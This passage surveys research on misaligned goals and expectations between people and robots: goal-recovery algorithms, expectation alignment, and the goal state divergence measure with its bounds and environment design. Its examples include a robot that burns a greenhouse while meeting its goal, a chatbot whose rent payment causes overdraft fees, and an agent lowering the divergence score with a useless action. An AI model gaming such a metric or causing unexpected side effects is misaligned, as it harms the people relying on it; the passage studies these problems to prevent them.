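Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that deciding whether the robot can satisfy the true goal with at most $K$ questions is at least PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and ordinary classical planning is among the hardest problems in it. The proof turns any planning problem into a goal-recovery problem. It gives the person a model containing one action that has no preconditions and makes the whole goal true, and the person's plan is just that action. The robot then knows exactly what the person wants but still has to solve the original planning problem. The result therefore shows that recovering a goal is no easier than planning, but not that the questions make it any harder.

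Their algorithm always finds a plan if one exists, because in the worst case it asks about every fluent. To see how often it could ask about fewer, they took five problems from each of five standard planning domains and ran the algorithm ten times on each. They removed one fluent at random from each goal and created the human model by randomly removing preconditions and delete effects from the actions. The baseline asked about every extra fluent in the expected state.

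| Domain | Questions in the baseline | Problems that needed no questions | Average questions in the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3 to 8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6 to 7.3 |
| Driverlog | 21 to 26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24 to 25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14 |
| Logistics | 12 to 13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8 to 10.8 |
| Rover | 42 to 69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

The algorithm needed no questions in 13 of the 25 problems, and the average time per problem never exceeded 35 seconds. Most of the reduction in questions comes from those 13 problems, in which the robot could reproduce the person's whole expected state. In the others, it often asked many questions. In Blocksworld it asked about 90% as many as the baseline, and in one rover task it asked 29, which is more than most people would answer.

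Mechergui and Sreedharan attribute the weak result in Blocksworld to its small number of fluents. Another likely reason is that their human model lacks some delete effects, so the simulated person can expect impossible states, such as a robot arm that is both holding a block and empty. The robot must then ask which of the two conditions to give up. The simulated person also answered every question correctly, which a real person might not.

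### From goals to expectations

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea from planning goals, which are a simple kind of objective, to reward functions and actions with uncertain outcomes. It uses a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various states with known probabilities. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards given less weight.

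They treat a reward function as a means to an end. The person has certain expectations about where the agent will and won't go, and chooses a reward that they think will make these come true. Each expectation is a triple $\langle S_e, \mathcal{O}, k \rangle$, made up of a set of states, a comparison such as $=$ or $>$, and a number. A policy $\pi$ satisfies it if

$$\sum_{s \in S_e} x^{\pi}(s) \;\; \mathcal{O} \;\; k$$

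where $x^\pi(s)$ is the occupancy frequency, a measure of how much the policy visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. "Never enter the flower bed" becomes $\langle \{\text{flower bed}\}, =, 0 \rangle$, and "get to the shed" becomes $\langle \{\text{shed}\}, >, 0 \rangle$. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't suppose that anyone carries such numbers in their head. They also explain why people don't simply hand over the whole list. It may be very long, and people leave out what they think can't happen, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

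A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the agent might choose satisfies all their expectations in the human model. It is misspecified if, in the agent model, some optimal policy violates at least one expectation. This is stricter than the definition of a misaligned goal, because it counts only bad behaviour that an optimal agent might choose.

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some situations every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. In their example, an agent can press one of two buttons. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and in either state the agent can do nothing more. The supervisor wants the safe state but has the buttons mixed up. To get the safe state in the human model, the supervisor must reward the button they believe is safe, which in reality sends the agent to the unsafe state. A reward for the other button would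 work, but the supervisor would reject it as a mistake.

The proof depends on Mechergui and Sreedharan's formal setting, which attaches rewards to actions taken in states. The agent takes no action once it has arrived, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a button. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state directly, that reward would work in both models, because an agent that knows what the buttons do would press the right one. The example is therefore a good argument for describing outcomes and leaving the method to the agent. Mechergui and Sreedharan use it to argue against the idea that a person has one true reward, which it supports less well. They conclude that methods such as inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence of a single true reward, can't work in general. Expectations do carry over between the models, since "end up in the safe state"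 means the same in both.

### Finding the states that matter

The algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* handles a simpler case, in which the person wants the agent to visit some states and avoid others. It assumes that the agent has access to the human model and that the person expects the agent to follow an optimal policy in that model.

The robot can then use the reward alone to narrow down which states the person might want it to avoid or visit. If some optimal policy in the human model passes through a state, the person can't have meant to forbid that state, or they would have chosen a different reward. Nor can the person be counting on a visit to a state that some optimal policy skips. The robot therefore treats states that no optimal policy visits as possibly forbidden, and states that every optimal policy visits as possibly required. It finds both sets with linear programming, a standard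 and fairly fast optimisation method.

Next, the robot looks for a policy in its own model that respects both sets completely. If it finds none, the same calculation shows which states prevent this, and the robot asks "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" about them. It updates the sets after each answer and tries again.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this in five kinds of grid world, small maps on which an agent moves from square to square. In each, the human model was slightly wrong. For example, the person didn't know about a moving walkway or was mistaken about where the puddles were. They compared their method with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which used the same two sets of states but couldn't ask questions. These are the averages for the largest map of each kind.

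| Domain | Squares on the map | Questions asked | Time | Expectations violated by inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 121 | 14.3 | 139 s | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 121 | 11.8 | 135 s | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 144 | 4.4 | 225 s | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 121 | 2.4 | 133 s | 1.3 |
| Maze | 81 | 7.5 | 35 s | 1.4 |

The algorithm guarantees that any policy it returns violates no expectations. Inverse reward design took less than a second but violated some expectations in almost every case. Only the algorithm could ask questions, so the comparison mainly shows that asking helps. A third method, which also asks questions, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

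The guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true, and people don't always expect the optimal policy. An appendix covers the case where the person might have had any reasonably good policy in mind. The robot must then treat every state that at least one of those policies avoids or visits as suspect. This makes the sets of suspect states larger and presumably increases the number of questions.

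### Where the human model comes from

Both algorithms simulate the person's beliefs, so the robot has to know what those beliefs are. This is the most serious objection to the approach, because the person doesn't know that the beliefs in question are wrong. *Goal Alignment* replies that most work on human-aware planning makes the same assumption, and that future work could relax it. *Expectation Alignment* adds that a robot could learn the human model, and cites work by Reddy and colleagues (2018) and by Gong and Zhang (2020) on inferring how people think the world works from their behaviour.

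Learning beliefs from behaviour is difficult because beliefs and wishes can explain the same choice. A tourist who walks past a metro station may not know about the metro or may want to see the river. If the robot wrongly assumes ignorance, it will unhelpfully suggest the metro to a tourist who wants to see the river. More observations can distinguish the two explanations, but a person often gives a robot a new kind of task only once.

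Tulli and colleagues weaken the assumption by giving the robot a set of possible human models. In each model, a bottleneck is a state that the agent must pass through on every route to the goal. The tourist never mentions the river crossing because it is a bottleneck in their model and so, like the water in the tea, looks unavoidable to them. The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the models and treats each as something the person might want. It then works out which of them it can visit on a single journey, asking as few questions as it can on average. Tulli and colleagues prove that it should ask first about bottlenecks it can't reach at all, because it would eventually need those answers anyway.

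In tests on small mazes, this strategy needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on a 4-by-4 grid, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. On 8-by-8 grids, it averaged 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments, but saved none in the fourth. Tulli and colleagues ran each configuration only three times, and some of the differences on 6-by-6 grids weren't statistically significant.

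They point out that a robot that knows nothing about the person could in principle start with every possible model. But for any state, there is a model in which every route passes through that state, so the robot would have to suspect every state. Their method therefore still needs a fairly good idea of what the person might believe.

### Asking a language model to find the hidden goal

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests whether language models can make the same inference without a special algorithm. In its motivating example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting a credit card payment at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the customer's current account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees.

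The tests use 100 planning problems from each of five domains. Sikes and Sreedharan removed one to five fluents from the goal given to the robot and added two to four false facts to the person's idea of the initial state. Each language model received both planning models and the person's plan, and had to name the person's full goal. An answer counted as correct only if it included every fluent in the goal and no others.

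No model asked a question on its own, although the prompt was a direct request for an answer. In a second experiment, the models were instructed to ask questions first, and another language model, which had been shown the true goal, answered their questions in place of a person. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the two models that completed most of the problems, with the same wording of the final request in both experiments.

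| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Childsnack | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Driverlog | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Satellite | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Asking helped a great deal in Blocksworld but made Qwen worse in the other four domains, perhaps partly because the models started to add goals that the person didn't have. The share of Qwen's answers with such extra goals rose from 11% to 36%. The stand-in for the person often listed the hidden goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and at other times gave false information. The models were fairly small, with 26 and 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for stronger systems. Sikes and Sreedharan say that their results don't show that asking always helps.

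Like the three studies before it, this one used a simulated person. Sikes and Sreedharan say that experiments with a human would have been too expensive, and Tulli and colleagues name user studies as an immediate next step. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) did include real participants, but it tested the robot's beliefs about the person rather than the person's beliefs about the robot. The researchers paired people with robots that were either right or wrong about their partner's attitude to risk. Teams in which the robot was wrong earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with real people. In the simulations, the researchers had access to the person's model of the robot, and a mistaken robot's actions were more surprising under that model. They had no such model for the real participants,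 and instead surveyed them about how trustworthy the robot seemed.

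## Goal state divergence as a measure of the gap

Goal state divergence is the set of fluents on which the expected state and the achieved state disagree. Computing it doesn't require anyone to say which of those fluents matter. The methods for recovering a hidden goal use the expected state differently, as a list of things the person might want.

### Comparing two final states

Sikes and colleagues first define the state divergence of any two states $s^1$ and $s^2$. It is their symmetric difference, the set of fluents that are true in one state and false in the other:

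$$SD(s^1,s^2) = s^1 \,\Delta\, s^2 = (s^1 \setminus s^2) \cup (s^2 \setminus s^1)$$

The size of this set is the Hamming distance between the two states. If each state is written as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per fluent, the distance is the number of positions at which the strings differ.

Goal state divergence applies this to the ends of two plans. Let $\pi^H$ be the plan that the person expects and $\pi^R$ the plan that the agent carries out. As before, $T^H(\pi)$ is the state in which a plan ends in the human model, and $T^R(\pi)$ the state in which it ends in the agent model. Then

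$$GSD = T^H(\pi^H) \,\Delta\, T^R(\pi^R)$$

Each plan runs in its own model, from its own initial state. Both models contain the same goal specification, so the two final states always agree on the goal's fluents. If the goal fixes $k$ of the $n$ fluents, the size of the divergence is at most $n-k$, which is 6 in the greenhouse example.

| Fluent | Expected state | Achieved state | Differs |
|---|---|---|---|
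| watered | true | true | no |
| pail_available | true | true | no |
| pail_used | true | false | yes |
| hose_available | false | true | yes |
| hose_used | false | true | yes |
| lamps_broken | false | true | yes |
| fire | false | true | yes |

The divergence is the set of the last five fluents, so its size is 5. Only three of them are unanticipated side effects: hose_used, lamps_broken and fire. The person expected the robot to change pail_used, but it didn't. Nobody changed hose_available; the hose was there all along, but the person didn't know.

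The size of the divergence is therefore not a count of unanticipated side effects, and it can also be too low. Suppose the person wrongly believes that the lamps are already broken. The expected state then includes lamps_broken, and the divergence falls to 4, even though the robot broke working lamps.

Sikes and colleagues allow the two models in the definition to be the same one, so the measure can separate two kinds of mistake. If the agent could carry out the person's plan, the first comparison is between where that plan ends in the human model and where it ends in the agent model. This measures how wrong the person is about the results of their own plan. The second comparison is between where the person's plan and the agent's plan end, both in the agent model. This measures the effect of the agent choosing a different plan. In the greenhouse, the pail plan ends in states that differ only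 on hose_available, so the first comparison gives 1. The second gives 4, because using the hose instead of the pail changes pail_used, hose_used, lamps_broken and fire. The two numbers add up to the total of 5 here, but in general the total can be smaller than the sum, because a fluent that differs in both comparisons has the same value in the expected and achieved states.

### Why the exact value is usually unknown

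Anyone can inspect the achieved state in the greenhouse, but the expected state depends on a plan that exists only in the person's head. Sikes and colleagues point out that several plans may satisfy the goal, and the person could have any of them in mind. The greenhouse example avoids this problem only because the human model is so small that every plan in it ends in the same state.

The difficulty appears if we add a fluent pail_shelved, which is true at the start and becomes false when the robot uses the pail. Suppose the person thinks the robot can put the pail back afterwards. If they expect it to do so, the hose plan still has a divergence of 5, because the pail never leaves its shelf. If they expect it to leave the pail out, the divergence is 6. Both expectations are consistent with the human model.

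Sikes's thesis initially assumes that the robot has access to both the person's plan and their model, but then allows the plan to be unknown while keeping the assumption about the model. A person who has worked with an earlier version of the robot, for instance, will probably expect the new one to have the same abilities. A robot could also reuse one human model for several tasks, or for several people who hold the same beliefs. Access to the model is fairly plausible in a workplace where everyone has had the same training, but much less so for a member of the public who gives a robot one instruction. If the human model is wrong, the divergence compares the achieved state with a state that nobody expected.

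Knowing the human model wouldn't be enough for the robot to avoid divergence. Sikes and colleagues note that there may be no plan valid in both models. Even a plan that is valid in both can reach different end states, as the pail plan does.

### Upper and lower bounds

If the plans are unknown, one can still ask how large or small the divergence could be. Write $\Pi_H$ for the set of all plans in the human model and $\Pi_R$ for the set of all plans in the agent model. Sikes and colleagues define the worst and best cases as

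$$GD^{\uparrow} = \max_{\pi^H \in \Pi_H,\; \pi^R \in \Pi_R} \left| T^H(\pi^H) \,\Delta\, T^R(\pi^R) \right|$$

$$GD^{\downarrow} = \min_{\pi^H \in \Pi_H,\; \pi^R \in \Pi_R} \left| T^H(\pi^H) \,\Delta\, T^R(\pi^R) \right|$$

The true divergence lies between $GD^{\downarrow}$ and $GD^{\uparrow}$. The plan that the person expects is in $\Pi_H$ and the plan that the agent carries out is in $\Pi_R$, so their divergence is one of the values over which the formulas take the minimum and maximum. Both bounds exist whenever each model has at least one plan. A model may have infinitely many plans, because an agent can repeat actions, but they end in finitely many states.

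In the greenhouse, every plan in the human model ends in the state that the pail produces, so there are three final states left to compare with it.

| Agent's plan | Cost | Fluents that differ from the expected state | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the pail | 3 | hose_available | 1 |
| Use both tools | 4 | hose_available, hose_used, lamps_broken, fire | 4 |
| Use the hose | 1 | hose_available, hose_used, lamps_broken, fire, pail_used | 5 |

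The divergence has an upper bound of 5 and a lower bound of 1. It reaches the lower bound when the agent uses the pail, as the person expects, leaving the two models to disagree only about whether there is a hose. No plan can bring the divergence below 1, because neither of the agent's actions removes the hose. A planner can find both bounds by searching for the pairs of plans that agree least and most, without listing every pair.

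An upper bound of zero guarantees that the two final states match. This requires every plan in either model to end in the same single state, and most ordinary goals leave far more open than that. A lower bound of zero guarantees only that some plan of the agent's would end in the same state as some plan the person might have in mind. In their 2024 abstract, Sikes and colleagues claim that suitable changes to the environment can prevent mismatches. In the 2026 version, they claim only that such changes can reduce them, which is safer whenever the upper bound stays above zero.

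The proof also assumes that the person simulates their plan correctly. If they know all the facts about the hose and the lamps but fail to connect them, they will expect a different state from the one their knowledge implies, and the expected state could lie outside the bounds. Sikes and colleagues list limited powers of inference among the causes of mismatched expectations. To include such an oversight in the calculation, a modeller has to write it into the human model as a false belief, for example by leaving fire out of the hose action's effects.

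### Counting only likely plans

An upper bound over all plans can be very loose, because it includes plans that the agent would never choose and the person would never think of. Sikes and colleagues give the example of someone who moves the hose to the far end of the greenhouse. The robot could still fetch it, so a plan that uses the hose still exists and the upper bound does not change. Only removing the hose or making it unreachable would lower the bound. Conversely, blocking an inefficient plan that the robot would never have used can lower the bound without changing the actual divergence.

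The thesis gives another example, in which the robot turns ten circles before it waters the plants. The circling does not affect the bounds unless some fluent records it, because a roundabout plan affects them only if it ends in a different state.

In an appendix, Sikes restricts both sets of plans. For the agent, she keeps only the optimal ones. For the person, she uses a noisily rational model, in which cheaper plans are more likely but none is impossible:

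$$P(\pi) \propto e^{-\beta\, c(\pi)}$$

Here $c(\pi)$ is the cost of the plan in the human model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favours lower-cost plans. At $\beta = 0$ every plan is equally likely, while a large $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the lowest-cost plans. Sikes then drops every plan whose probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$, which is the same as dropping every plan above a certain cost.

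Suppose the person considers only two ways for the robot to water the plants, with the pail at a cost of 3 or with a drinking cup at a cost of 6. With $\beta = 1$, the pail plan has a probability of about 95% and the cup plan about 5%, so a 10% threshold removes the cup plan. With $\beta = 0.2$, the probabilities are about 65% and 35%, so both plans stay.

Considering fewer pairs cannot raise the maximum or lower the minimum, so the restricted bounds always lie within the unrestricted ones. The simplest case also restricts the person to optimal plans. Sikes shows that an ordinary planner can compute the bounds for this case with suitable action costs.

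In the greenhouse, the agent's only optimal plan uses the hose, so both restricted bounds are 5. If someone moves the hose so that using it costs 5, the optimal plan uses the pail instead, and both restricted bounds fall to 1.

| Cost of using the hose | All plans: lower and upper bound | Optimal plans only: lower and upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| 3, the same as the pail | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
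| 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 1 |

For the greenhouse, the restricted bounds are much more useful. They show that the robot will certainly start a fire in the original arrangement and that moving the hose prevents it, whereas the unrestricted bounds are the same in all three rows. They also suit the thesis's aims better, because Sikes wants the robot to achieve its goal with the most efficient plan. Her main chapters nevertheless use the unrestricted bounds.

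Restricting the plans weakens the guarantee, because the bounds then enclose the true divergence only if the actual plans are among those that remain. An agent that runs out of time may settle for an excluded, suboptimal plan, such as fetching the distant hose. The person may also have an unlikely plan in mind, and many individually unlikely plans can be likely in total. For example, if there are twenty plans, each with a probability of 5%, a threshold of 10% removes all of them.

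Sikes also gives a formula for estimating the divergence from the two bounds, and it is easy to misuse:

$$GSD \approx GD^{\uparrow} - GD^{\downarrow}$$

She compares the difference to a confidence interval, where a smaller difference means a more certain estimate. That comparison is fair, because the difference measures uncertainty about the divergence rather than the divergence itself. With optimal plans only, the difference is $5 - 5 = 0$ when the robot burns down the greenhouse and $1 - 1 = 0$ when it uses the pail. A reader who took the formula literally would conclude that the expected and achieved states match, but they differ in both cases.

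Sikes and colleagues handle this better in the preprint by describing the unknown value with its upper bound, lower bound and the gap between them. Someone who needs a single number could instead average over the possible plans. If the robot uses the hose with probability 0.9 and the pail with probability 0.1, the average size is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 4.6$.

### A misplaced pail counts as much as a fire

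The size of the divergence weights every fluent equally. If the robot leaves the pail on the floor when the person expected it on the shelf, that adds 1, and so does burning down the greenhouse. It also doesn't matter whether a fluent is unexpectedly true or unexpectedly false, so a fire that the person expected but that never happened would add 1 too.

When every difference counts equally, an agent can lower its divergence with a useless action. For example, after the robot has set the greenhouse on fire with the hose, it can lower its divergence from 5 to 4 by watering the burning plants with the pail, because pail_used then has the value that the person expected.

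Sikes acknowledges the problem and leaves it to future work to separate hazardous differences from benign ones. The obvious repair is to give each fluent $f$ a weight $w(f)$ and add up the weights of the fluents that differ:

$$D_w = \sum_{f \in GSD} w(f)$$

For example, fire could have a weight of 100, lamps_broken 10, and pail_used and hose_used 1 each. Finding out that the greenhouse has a hose does no harm, so hose_available gets 0.

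| Agent's plan | Unweighted size | Weighted size |
|---|---|---|
| Use the pail | 1 | 0 |
| Use both tools | 4 | 111 |
| Use the hose | 5 | 112 |

The two plans that end in a fire now have almost the same score, far from the safe plan's. The proof of the bounds still holds, because it depends only on which plans are in the two sets, not on how one scores a pair.

Like action costs and longer goals, though, weights help only if somebody has foreseen the fire. They have some advantage over a longer goal, because an engineer who knows the robot well could set them once for every instruction from every user. But an engineer who can foresee the fire could also just forbid it.

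The unweighted size also depends on how the modeller divides the world into fluents. If the model has a separate fluent for fire in each of the greenhouse's twelve beds, the same fire can add 12 to the divergence instead of 1. In the blocks world, if the robot leaves block A on block B when the person expected A to be on the table, one block is out of place but three fluents typically differ: whether A is on B, whether A is on the table and whether the top of B is clear. A divergence of 3 in one domain therefore can't be compared with a divergence of 3 in another, and neither measures harm. Comparing plans within a single model is safer, as long as the modeller hasn't described one part of the world in much more detail than the rest.

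### What happens along the way

Goal state divergence compares only the final states of two plans. Sikes and colleagues accept that intermediate states can matter just as much for safety, and they address this by recording those states in extra fluents such as pail_used and hose_used.

Tulli and colleagues' tourist example is a good test of this reply. If the model contains only the tourist's location, the tourist is at the museum in both the expected and achieved states, and the divergence is empty. If the fluents crossed_river, visited_centre and used_metro are added, all three differ between the two states and the divergence has size 3. The reply is therefore formally correct, but somebody has to know which fluents to add, and a modeller who shares the tourist's view of the city could easily leave these out.

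A cautious modeller could add, for every fluent, a record of whether it was ever true. This raises the number of fluents from $n$ to $2n$ and the number of possible states from $2^n$ to $2^{2n}$, or from 128 to 16,384 for the seven greenhouse fluents. The records still wouldn't show how long something lasted, in what order things happened, or whether two things were ever true at once. For instance, the heat lamps and the water are each harmless alone, so a useful record would have to show that the lamps were hot while the water was on them.

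### Effects outside the shared vocabulary

Sikes and colleagues assume that both models use the same fluents. If water from the hose seeps under the wall and ruins the neighbour's carpet, and no fluent describes the carpet, the divergence will not include the damage.

An effect can also be missing from the agent model alone. Suppose both models have fluents for fire and broken lamps, but the modeller has left these two effects out of the agent's hose action. The predicted final state then contains no fire or broken lamps, and the divergence of the hose plan is 3 instead of 5 (pail_used, hose_available and hose_used). These three fluents still show that the robot will use an unexpected tool. But if the person also expected the hose, and their own model omitted the same effects, the computed divergence would be zero even though the greenhouse would still burn.

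A shared vocabulary also creates a difficulty for fluents that the person has never considered, because every fluent in the expected state must be either true or false. A person who has never wondered whether hot lamps can shatter gets the same value for lamps_broken as a person who is certain that they will stay intact. Similarly, if the modeller includes a fluent for something as trivial as which way the pail's handle points, the human model must give it a value, and the robot's choice may add to the divergence even though the person had no expectation about the handle.

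Finally, Sikes and colleagues assume that the robot receives the person's goal specification unchanged. The measure therefore covers cases in which the robot achieves the specified goal but the rest of the world differs from what the person expected, not cases in which the robot misunderstands the specification.

### Comparing plans instead of final states

Explicable planning also deals with people's mistaken models of the agent, but it focuses on the agent's actions rather than the resulting state. The agent takes the person's model as given and looks for a plan of its own that resembles the one the person expects. *EAGER*, Zhang's summary of a project on human-robot teams, describes a method that uses distances between plans to measure how explicable a plan is.

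Sikes describes two earlier approaches of this kind. One learns a scheme for labelling a robot's actions and uses the labels to calculate how explicable and predictable a plan is. The other learns a distance between the robot's plan and the expected plan, then searches for a plan that people will find easier to understand.

These methods and goal state divergence can give opposite results. In the comparison below, two plans are at distance zero if they contain the same actions in the same order.

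| Situation | Distance between the plans | Size of the goal state divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The person expects the pail, and the robot uses the hose | Above zero | 5 |
| The person expects the hose but doesn't know it can start a fire, and the robot uses the hose | Zero | 2 |
| The person expects the robot to carry the pail through the front door, and it uses the back door | Above zero | 0, if no fluent records the route and the person is right about everything else |

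In the second situation, the robot behaves just as the person expects until the lamps shatter. Under a method that compared only actions, this plan would count as perfectly explicable, but the divergence contains lamps_broken and fire. This is a strong reason to compare final states when the concern is side effects. In safe explicable planning, which Sikes also discusses, a designer instead sets a safety bound, and the robot may choose only among plans that respect it.

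Explicable planning is better in the third situation if the person cares about the route. A robot that suddenly appears at the back door may startle somebody, even if everything ends up in its place. Adding a fluent for the route would include this in the divergence, but each such fluent also makes the measure more like a distance between plans. Two of the five fluents in the greenhouse divergence, pail_used and hose_used, already record the method. Without them, the hose plan would have a divergence of 3 and the pail plan would still have 1. If every action had its own fluent, a robot that took a harmless detour could have a larger divergence than one that took the expected route and burned down the greenhouse.

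## Computing the bounds and changing the environment to lower them

One can find the greenhouse's bounds by hand, but most domains have too many plans for that. Sikes and colleagues therefore compile the question into an ordinary planning problem and use a standard planner to search for the two plans whose final states agree least or most. They extend this compilation to search for changes to the environment that lower the bounds.

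### One planning problem for two plans

The compiled problem has two copies of every fluent, one for the agent model and one for the human model, so watered becomes robot_watered and human_watered. Each copy takes its starting value from its own model's initial state. In the greenhouse, robot_hose_available starts true and human_hose_available starts false.

Every action also has a human copy and a robot copy. The human copy of "use the pail" depends on and changes only the human fluents, and the robot copy depends on and changes only the robot fluents. The human copies represent what the person imagines the robot doing, not what the person does.

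Two extra fluents work as switches. Every human action has human_can_act as an additional precondition, and every robot action has robot_can_act. Each original fluent also gets a marker, such as compared_watered, which becomes true once the planner has compared the two copies of that fluent. A complete solution has five phases.

1. At the start only human_can_act is true, so the planner can use only human actions. With these it builds the plan that the person imagines.
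2. When that plan has achieved the goal in the human model, a switch action makes human_can_act false and robot_can_act true.
3. The planner builds the agent's plan from the robot actions.
4. When that plan has achieved the goal in the agent model, a second switch action makes robot_can_act false. No action can now alter either final state.
5. The planner performs one compare action for each original fluent.

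Each compare action comes in four versions: both copies true, both false, only the robot's true, and only the human's true. The planner can apply only the version whose preconditions match the two final states. The action then sets the marker to true, which prevents the comparison from being repeated. The goal of the compiled problem is to achieve the original goal in both copies and set every marker.

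For the greenhouse, this gives 23 fluents (seven for the robot, seven for the human, seven markers and two switches) and 34 actions, 28 of them compare actions. The number of possible states rises from 128 to about 8.4 million, although the planner can reach only a tiny fraction of them.

Sikes and colleagues also describe a "flattened" version in which both switches are on from the start, so the planner can interleave the two plans without having to put the human plan first. The bounds stay the same, but the planner has more orderings to search. Two plans of five actions each, for example, can be interleaved in 252 ways, all with the same result.

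### How prices turn a planner into a measuring tool

An optimal planner minimises total cost, so the costs assigned to actions determine which pair of plans it returns. Sikes and colleagues give every human and robot action a cost of 1 and every switch a cost of 0. They ignore the action costs from the original models, which is right because the bounds cover all plans, whatever their cost. Comparing a fluent incurs the agreement cost if the final states agree on it and the disagreement cost if they differ.

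For the upper bound, the agreement cost is very high and the disagreement cost is zero, so the planner avoids agreement wherever it can. For the lower bound, the costs are reversed, so the planner avoids disagreement wherever it can. In both cases, the bound is the number of disagreement actions in the planner's solution.

The disagreement cost has to exceed the cost of any loop-free pair of plans, or the planner may return the wrong bound. Suppose the robot could also carry the hose out of the greenhouse in ten actions without changing anything else. The true lower bound would be 0, because the robot could water the plants with the pail and then remove the hose. But with a disagreement cost of 5, the planner would choose one disagreement over ten extra actions with a total cost of 10, and it would report a lower bound of 1.

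A plan without loops never visits a state twice, so with $n$ fluents it has at most $2^n - 1$ actions. The planner has no use for loops, since cutting one out saves cost and leaves the final state unchanged. Two plans together therefore cost at most $2(2^n - 1)$. If the price $P$ is higher than that, then for any number $k$ of priced comparisons

$$kP + 2(2^n - 1) < (k+1)P$$

so avoiding one more priced comparison is always worth the longest possible detour. In the greenhouse the threshold is 254. Sikes and colleagues use a much larger one, $2^{2n}$, or 16,384 here, which is safe but unnecessary. Both thresholds become impractical quickly. At 95 fluents, the size of the largest problem in Sikes's tests, even the smaller threshold is about $8 \times 10^{28}$, too big for an ordinary 64-bit integer. A far lower price would usually work, because real plans are nowhere near that long, but somebody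 would have to justify it for each domain.

With a price of 1,000, the three possible pairs of plans in the greenhouse cost the following.

| Person's plan | Agent's plan | Agreements | Disagreements | Total when agreement is expensive | Total when disagreement is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pail | Pail | 6 | 1 | 6,002 | 1,002 |
| Pail | Pail and hose | 3 | 4 | 3,003 | 4,003 |
| Pail | Hose | 2 | 5 | 2,002 | 5,002 |

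When agreement actions have a high cost, the lowest-cost solution has a total cost of 2,002. The planner uses the pail in the human copy, flips the switch, uses the hose in the robot copy and flips the second switch. It then performs two agreement actions and five disagreement actions, so the upper bound is 5. When disagreement actions have a high cost, the planner uses the pail in both copies, for a total cost of 1,002. It performs six agreement actions and one disagreement action, so the lower bound is 1.

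Bounds that cover only optimal plans need different action costs, with human actions costing the most, robot actions less and comparisons the least. The planner then never accepts a costlier human plan to improve the robot plan or the comparison, or a costlier robot plan to improve the comparison. Sikes requires the new costs to keep the actions in their original order of cost, which isn't quite enough, because the order of the plans can still change. Suppose one plan has a single action of cost 3 and another has two actions of cost 2 each. New costs of 10 and 4 keep the order of the actions, but the second plan now costs less than the first.

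Multiplying all costs in a model by the same large enough number avoids this. In the greenhouse, one can multiply the robot's costs by 8 and the human's by 40, and add a cost of at most 1 per comparison. The planner then picks the pail for the human at a cost of 120 and the hose for the robot at a cost of 8, whichever kind of comparison has the added cost. Both restricted bounds are then 5, which is correct.

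### The design problem

Environment design means changing an agent's surroundings before it acts, so that it behaves differently. Sikes traces the idea to work by Zhang and Parkes in 2008, who used limited incentives to steer an agent towards particular policies. To apply it to goal state divergence, Sikes and colleagues define a design problem with five parts:

$$\mathcal{DP} = \langle \mathcal{M}^R, \mathcal{M}^H, \mathbb{U}, \Lambda, \mathcal{C} \rangle$$

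The first two are the agent model and the human model. $\mathbb{U}$ is the set of changes that the designer may make, $\Lambda$ gives the model that results from a change, and $\mathcal{C}$ gives the cost of making it. A design $\xi$ is any selection from $\mathbb{U}$. The task is to find the cheapest design that keeps both bounds within chosen limits $\ell$ and $u$:

$$\min_{\xi \subseteq \mathbb{U}} \mathcal{C}(\xi) \quad \text{such that} \quad GD^{\downarrow}(\mathcal{M}^R_\xi, \mathcal{M}^H_\xi) \le \ell \;\text{ and }\; GD^{\uparrow}(\mathcal{M}^R_\xi, \mathcal{M}^H_\xi) \le u$$

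The changes can affect almost any part of a model, including its preconditions, effects, costs, initial state and goal. In the greenhouse, a designer might move the plants, fit covers to the heat lamps or bring in another watering tool. The designer does this before the robot starts work, so the robot never has to question the person or reason about their beliefs.

The definition treats changes as independent, so the designer can make them in any order and add up their costs. Real changes sometimes depend on each other. For example, nobody can lock the hose in a cupboard before installing the cupboard. Sikes leaves such cases to future work. The designer also has to know how each change affects the person's beliefs. If a colleague takes the pail away overnight, pail_available becomes false in the agent model immediately, but it stays true in the human model until the person notices.

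### Searching for the smallest design

The main search algorithm handles a narrower version of the problem, in which the limit on the lower bound is zero and each change adds or removes one fluent in an initial state, at a cost of 1. Sikes and colleagues concentrate on initial states because they are usually the easiest things to change and because a modeller can express other changes through them. For example, if the hose action is modelled as breaking the lamps only when the fluent lamps_exposed is true, then fitting covers can be represented by removing lamps_exposed from the initial state.

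1. Set the budget to one change.
2. Ask a planner for a design that uses the whole budget and makes the lower bound zero.
3. If the planner finds one, compute the upper bound for the changed models. If it is within the limit $u$, return the design.
4. Otherwise exclude that design and go back to step 2.
5. If the planner finds no further design, add one to the budget and start again from step 2.

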